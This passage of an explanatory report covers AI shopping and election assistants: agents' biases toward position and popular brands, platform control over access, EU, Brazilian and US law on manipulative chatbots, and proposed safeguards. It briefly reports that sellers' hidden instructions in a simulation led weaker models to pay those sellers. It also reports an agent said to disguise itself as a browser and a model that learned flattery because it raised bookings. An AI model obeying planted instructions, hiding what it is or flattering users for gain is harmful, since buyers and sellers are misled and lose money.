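Newer models have improved in some ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions that sellers tried in the simulation, while weaker models often sent all their payments to sellers who used hidden instructions. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was one of two models that took the first offer every time in some tests. In a later poster on *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same general pattern with GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A product's position affects whether the models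 choose it, a sponsored label makes them less likely to choose it, and the shop's endorsement makes them more likely to. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit, again found that agents strongly favour the first option.

But a model update can change which sellers benefit. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. An update like that could shift sales from one shop to another overnight, even if neither had changed its products or prices.

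### Can small sellers get noticed?

Chatbots tend to recommend brands that are already popular. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 Italian shopping questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity, and collected 19,200 answers. The most popular fifth of brands, measured by Google searches for their names, appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Letting the models search the web did not reduce this advantage. In questions about travel, GPT included the names of many famous brands in its first search, before it had read any pages.

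Popular brands may be better, so the researchers also gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page fell from an average rank of 3.21 with its real brand and product names to 3.65 with invented ones. A little-known real brand also did better than an invented one, but a famous brand had no significant advantage over a little-known one. The disadvantage therefore falls mainly on companies too new for the model to have learned their names.

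Rewriting the page did not help in the study by Monaco and colleagues, but Allouah and colleagues did find gains. This may be because Monaco and colleagues required each rewrite to keep every fact and roughly the same length, whereas the seller's model in the other study could choose what to emphasise after seeing what sold. Improving the product may help a lesser-known brand more reliably than rewriting its page. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that known brands won almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared once the products differed in quality.

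Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could improve markets by making offers easier to find and compare. Someone with a leaking sink might ask two plumbers for a quote, while an agent could ask fifty and read all their reviews. A good plumber who can't afford to advertise would then have a better chance. The economists also warn that when requests are this easy to send, their number can overwhelm the people who receive them, as has already happened with job applications.

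Some evidence supports their optimism. In the Magentic simulation, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search gave the models the three best matches. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* cites research by Zheng and colleagues in which software that suggests search queries led people to consider and buy a wider range of products. Qiu and Mei cite a study of 973 online shops, where visitors who arrived through unpaid ChatGPT links bought more often than visitors from paid social media advertising. Shoppers can help as well, since Monaco and colleagues found that popular brands usually had a smaller advantage when the user first described their budget and circumstances.

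Large platforms are also opening their assistants to outside shops. Amazon's assistant can show more than 100 million products from over 400,000 other merchants and can buy tens of millions of those products for the customer. In the model from *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, a seller outside the platform has no sales until an assistant can find it, and then it makes a profit. But the platform may lose commission on those sales, which gives it a reason to make outside products harder to find.

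### Who controls access?

A provider that handles payment inside a conversation can charge sellers for reaching its users. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, starting with Etsy sellers, and charged merchants a fee on each completed purchase. The reported fee for merchants using Shopify was 4%. OpenAI said that the fee did not influence ChatGPT's product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout, along with their price, availability and quality. A merchant who refused to pay the fee could therefore lose a sale to one who paid it, even at the same price.

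In March 2026, OpenAI changed course and began letting merchants use their own checkouts. But by May, according to Qiu and Mei, Microsoft had a checkout in Copilot and Google was building shopping into its AI Mode.

Shops can refuse to let agents in. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon said the agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser and entered without permission. Perplexity replied that users have the right to choose who shops for them, and accused Amazon of bullying. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

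Amazon has reason to care about security, since an agent that logs in as a customer can see addresses and past orders. It also earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, much of it from sponsored listings that an agent might ignore. Amazon has also used its own agent on other companies' shopping sites, and some small retailers complained in early 2026 that it was offering their products without their consent.

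Amazon had also told OpenAI's software to stay off its pages. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which was to develop customised models for Amazon's products. The investment gives OpenAI a reason to favour Amazon in ChatGPT's shopping answers, though no published test shows that it does. Comparing answers from before and after the investment could test this, as it could for publishers' licensing deals.

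A company can also limit which assistants people can reach. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from using WhatsApp's business tools, starting on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT and Copilot left the service, while Meta AI remained built into it. Meta said the tools were meant for businesses serving their customers and that chatbots strained its systems. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case that month and told Meta in February that it intended to impose similar temporary measures. In March, Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year for a fee, though a high enough fee could keep them out as effectively as a ban.

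The main US case concerns Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. The remedies, decided in September 2025, extend to chatbots. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, although it may still pay for placement. It must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies whose chatbots need a good index of the web. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government filed its own appeal the next month. The remedies do not restrict which products Gemini recommends.

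## Which laws and safeguards apply, and how well do they fit the problem?

European consumer law already bans chatbots from ranking one hotel above another for undisclosed payment. No law in Europe or the United States deals as directly with a provider that secretly favours a political party for its own reasons, and American free-speech law would probably protect that provider. The EU's ban on manipulative AI seems to cover both cases but will probably miss them because it requires significant harm.

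### The AI Act's ban, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system if four conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
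4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission first published its interpretation of the ban in February 2025, and the final version, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dates from July. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding. No well-known ruling covers a chatbot's biased recommendations, so any claim about how the ban applies to the two cases is a prediction.

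Suppose the Miramar's owner pays for the assistant to favour the hotel. If the assistant says the street is quiet, the technique is plainly deceptive. If it only dwells on the breakfast terrace and calls the Alba "a long way out", every sentence is defensible. But the guidelines treat a technique as manipulative if it is designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively tends to do so. A hidden payment meets this condition because it deprives travellers of the fact they would need to correct for the slant. A secret instruction to favour a political party would also meet it.

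According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even without any intention to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must have planned the manipulation. The ban could therefore cover a model that learned to flatter users because flattery increased bookings. Such flattery is closer to Klenk's careless influence than to the hidden intention that Susser and colleagues require.

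The second and third conditions together describe a steering effect. In the invented example, steering raised the Miramar's bookings from 300 to 420 per 1,000 travellers. Nobody could show which travellers had changed their minds, but the Act mentions groups as well as individuals, so an average effect may be enough. The case is weaker for political persuasion, because hidden arguments barely moved opinions in the eight-week experiment. The ban also covers systems that aim to distort behaviour, but it still requires an altered decision, so a failed attempt might not count. A slanted answer to someone who asks how to vote on an obscure ballot measure would be easier to prosecute.

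Both cases run into trouble over harm. The Miramar costs €35 a night more than the Alba, so a traveller who stays three nights loses €105 and some sleep. The Act's preamble speaks of sufficiently important effects on health or financial interests, and adds that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The ban would fit much better if the assistant steered someone in debt towards a ruinous loan. A lawyer could also point to the Alba's losses, because the Act counts harm to other people. If the 120 extra guests at the Miramar would each have spent three nights at the Alba, it lost

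120 × 3 × €110 = €39,600.

Whether a competitor's lost trade counts is untested.

A voter who switches parties does not lose money or health. The switch harms the losing candidate and the fairness of the election, and a court would have to stretch the EU AI Act's concept of significant harm to include this. The Act separately classifies systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. But a provider that secretly favours a party is unlikely to declare that its assistant is intended to influence voting.

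### What other European laws add

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the hotel case better. Under the directive, showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking is always unfair, so an authority does not have to prove harm, or even that anyone changed their booking. The directive defines ranking as the prominence a trader gives to products, whatever the technology, so a chatbot's reply to a request for a hotel arguably qualifies. The authority would still have to find the payment. The directive covers only commerce, so it doesn't protect voters.

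On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit every trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. The proposal would also let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

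It is unclear whether the wording of a chatbot's answer would count as part of an "interface". According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, a leaked draft contained rules for AI shopping agents and listed ten manipulative designs, one of which was wrongly suggesting that a consumer has no alternatives. An assistant that hides the Alba comes close to that design. But *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the published proposal protects people well when AI agents are involved.

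The EU's regulation on the transparency of political advertising has applied since October 2025. Anyone who publishes a political advertisement must label it, name the sponsor and disclose the amount paid. The regulation bans targeting based on sensitive data, such as a profile of someone's political opinions. If a party paid an AI provider for favourable answers, the provider would have to label those answers as political advertising. If the provider favoured the party without being paid, the regulation might still apply, because its definition of political advertising includes a company's own activities when they are designed to influence a vote. An authority would need to prove that the answers were designed to do this, and the provider could reply that its assistant was only giving information.

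The Digital Services Act (DSA) targets risks to society, so it applies whether or not an individual user is harmed. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections and fundamental rights.

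These duties may not cover all of ChatGPT. It has 159.1 million search users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its assessment. They also expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, since the DSA lists media pluralism as a risk category. OpenAI must also submit to independent audits, publish a database of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. None of these duties apply to smaller assistants. Because the DSA requires companies to manage risks but does not define an unlawful slant, OpenAI itself would be the first to assess how its answers might affect an election.

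### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

Brazil's electoral court adopted a much simpler rule in March 2026. Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids AI providers to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if the user asks. Providers also may not express a preference or favour anyone indirectly. An investigator can identify a violation from the answer alone, without proving payment, motive or harm, but the finding depends on what counts as ranking.

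ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) describes a test in which a Brazilian technology institute put a dozen election questions to seven chatbots in March, before the resolution, and again in May. The test was strict, counting any ordering of candidates as ranking, whatever the criterion. The share of answers that ranked candidates rose from 66% to 78%. Meta AI went from 0% to 100% after Meta replaced its model, while DeepSeek fell from 73% to 36%. With so few questions, one different answer changes a chatbot's score by eight or nine percentage points. *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) reports that 90% of answers ranked candidates in the July round. The institute also counted answers that singled out a favourite or picked a few names without explaining why.

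A study that OpenAI commissioned reached a milder conclusion. Esposito (2026), in *Apesar de problemas, plataformas de IA tem cumprido normas do TSE*, reports that on 9 September researchers put 22 questions to four chatbots. ChatGPT and Grok ranked candidates in none of their answers, Gemini in 13.6% and Claude in 22.7%. These researchers did not count citing a registered opinion poll as ranking. Across all the rules they checked, the chatbots complied 65.6% to 68.4% of the time. Esposito says the rules took effect on 16 August, after the institute's July test, so providers may also have become more careful once the campaign began.

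Even a chatbot that tries to comply with the rule has to name one candidate first when it mentions several. In a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, Lula came before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that named both. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, stresses that this is not a sign of political preference. Randomising the order would solve that problem. A bigger problem is that the rule also bans help voters want, such as matching their views to party programmes. The rule also would not easily catch an assistant that names no candidates but slants its account of crime or taxes.

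### Disclosure and free speech in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A secretly sponsored hotel recommendation fits this description. In non-binding advice in 2023, FTC staff wrote that people should know if a chatbot is steering them towards a product because of a commercial relationship, and that its output should distinguish paid content from the rest.

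State laws cover narrower cases. Since 2019, California has banned bots from hiding that they are bots in order to sell something or influence a vote. The ban does not affect ChatGPT, because its users know it is a bot. A 2025 Utah law comes closer to the problem by requiring mental health chatbots that promote a product in conversation to identify the advertisement and disclose the sponsor.

Political steering is largely outside these laws. American companies may spend money to support a candidate as long as they act independently of the campaign. If a provider coordinated its answers with a campaign, the help might be an illegal corporate contribution, but this would be hard to prove. The Republican National Committee made a similar complaint about Gmail after a study found that its spam filter caught more Republican than Democratic campaign emails. The Federal Election Commission dismissed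 the complaint in 2023 because it accepted that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons.

A law requiring chatbots to be politically neutral would be hard to defend under decades of Supreme Court precedent. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Broadcasters once had to cover both sides of public controversies. The Court upheld that requirement in 1969 because radio frequencies were scarce, but that reason hardly applies to chatbots.

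Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to decide the question at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots. But a provider that deliberately instructs its model to favour a political party is expressing a view, so it has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than a provider whose model came to favour one by accident. Deliberate steering may therefore be harder to prohibit than accidental bias.

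Courts are more willing to accept laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, so a duty to reveal who paid for a recommendation is much less likely to be struck down than a duty to be balanced. A provider that promised neutrality and secretly broke the promise might be liable for deceiving its customers, though vague promises are hard to enforce. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that YouTube's claims about its commitment to free expression were opinions, so they could not be false advertising.

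### What providers promise

The large providers have published rules for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The reorganised Spec leaves more to the model's judgement than earlier editions. The February 2025 edition was unusually concrete about steering, and prohibited models from pursuing their own agenda through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints.

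In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be even-handed on political questions and proposes a test for manipulation: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. The constitution also allows businesses that build on Claude to restrict what it does, but not to turn it against its users' basic interests.

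OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested their own models for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of it. The next month, Anthropic gave models matching requests from the left and the right and compared the answers. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed on 95% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 97% and Grok 4 on 96%. Anthropic published its questions and method, so anyone can repeat the test. But a model that scores well on known questions could still be slanted on others, or only for some users. An inspector would need the live system prompts, the rewards used in post-training and a sample of real conversations to check for that.

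Specific promises are also easier to check than values. Someone with access to OpenAI's systems could check whether advertising data ever reaches the model that writes the answers, but no similar check would show that a model respects "human agency".

### Six proposed safeguards

Labels can expose a sponsored box or a paid sentence, where a known sponsor has paid for a known piece of text. They would not expose a bias that the provider conceals or that comes from web pages written for chatbots. Even an accurate label may do little, since labels barely reduced persuasion in the e-book experiment. A provider could therefore obey a labelling law and still steer people. The AI Act's requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine is weaker still, because they would not learn whose interests the machine serves.

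A law could go further and require what OpenAI already promises, that advertising stay separate from the answer. This would prohibit a hotel from paying for a better description. If the law also covered training, it would prohibit rewarding a model for clicks during post-training. It would not stop a provider from favouring its own products or a political party that pays it nothing. Advertisers kept out of answers might also spend more on websites and articles that chatbots will quote, where users are even less likely to see who paid.

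Publishing system prompts would expose instructions like those xAI gave Grok, but not a preference that a provider builds in during post-training. Users would also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, unless an auditor could compare the two. Full publication would also help people who want to misuse the model by showing them which instructions they have to get around.

Access to data would help most in detecting steering aimed at a small group, which an auditor who samples accounts at random would probably miss. Under the DSA, approved researchers can request internal data about risks to society, and other researchers can use publicly accessible data. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the first route to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Publicly accessible data excludes private conversations, in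 which people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Removing names does not make such text anonymous, so researchers may have to run their analyses inside the provider's systems, where the provider decides what data to keep.

A duty of loyalty would require an assistant to put its user's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. In the formula for an adviser who takes commissions, the duty would remove the commission and leave only the buyer's benefit. It would therefore cover hidden payments, self-preferencing and exploitative flattery, whichever stage of the system produced them. Britain took a similar step when it banned commissions on investment advice at the end of 2012. Clients then had to pay for advice directly, and many with small savings went without. Chatbot users might be just as reluctant to pay, since people offered little for better recommendations in Schleef's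 experiment.

Loyalty is also harder to define in politics. An assistant that serves a user's stated views will tell conservatives and liberals different things, as GPT-5.5 did on abortion. One that serves a user's "real" interests has to decide what those are, and people fear AI having that power.

If people can choose among assistants, no official has to define neutrality. Users who can take their saved history to a rival can leave a provider they distrust, and anyone who asks two assistants the same question may notice that one leaves out the Alba. Choice offers little protection against biases that assistants share, as they did in the Dutch election test. It also depends on users wanting honest advice more than agreeable advice. If conservatives choose one assistant and liberals another, competition gives each provider a reason to tell its customers what they already believe.
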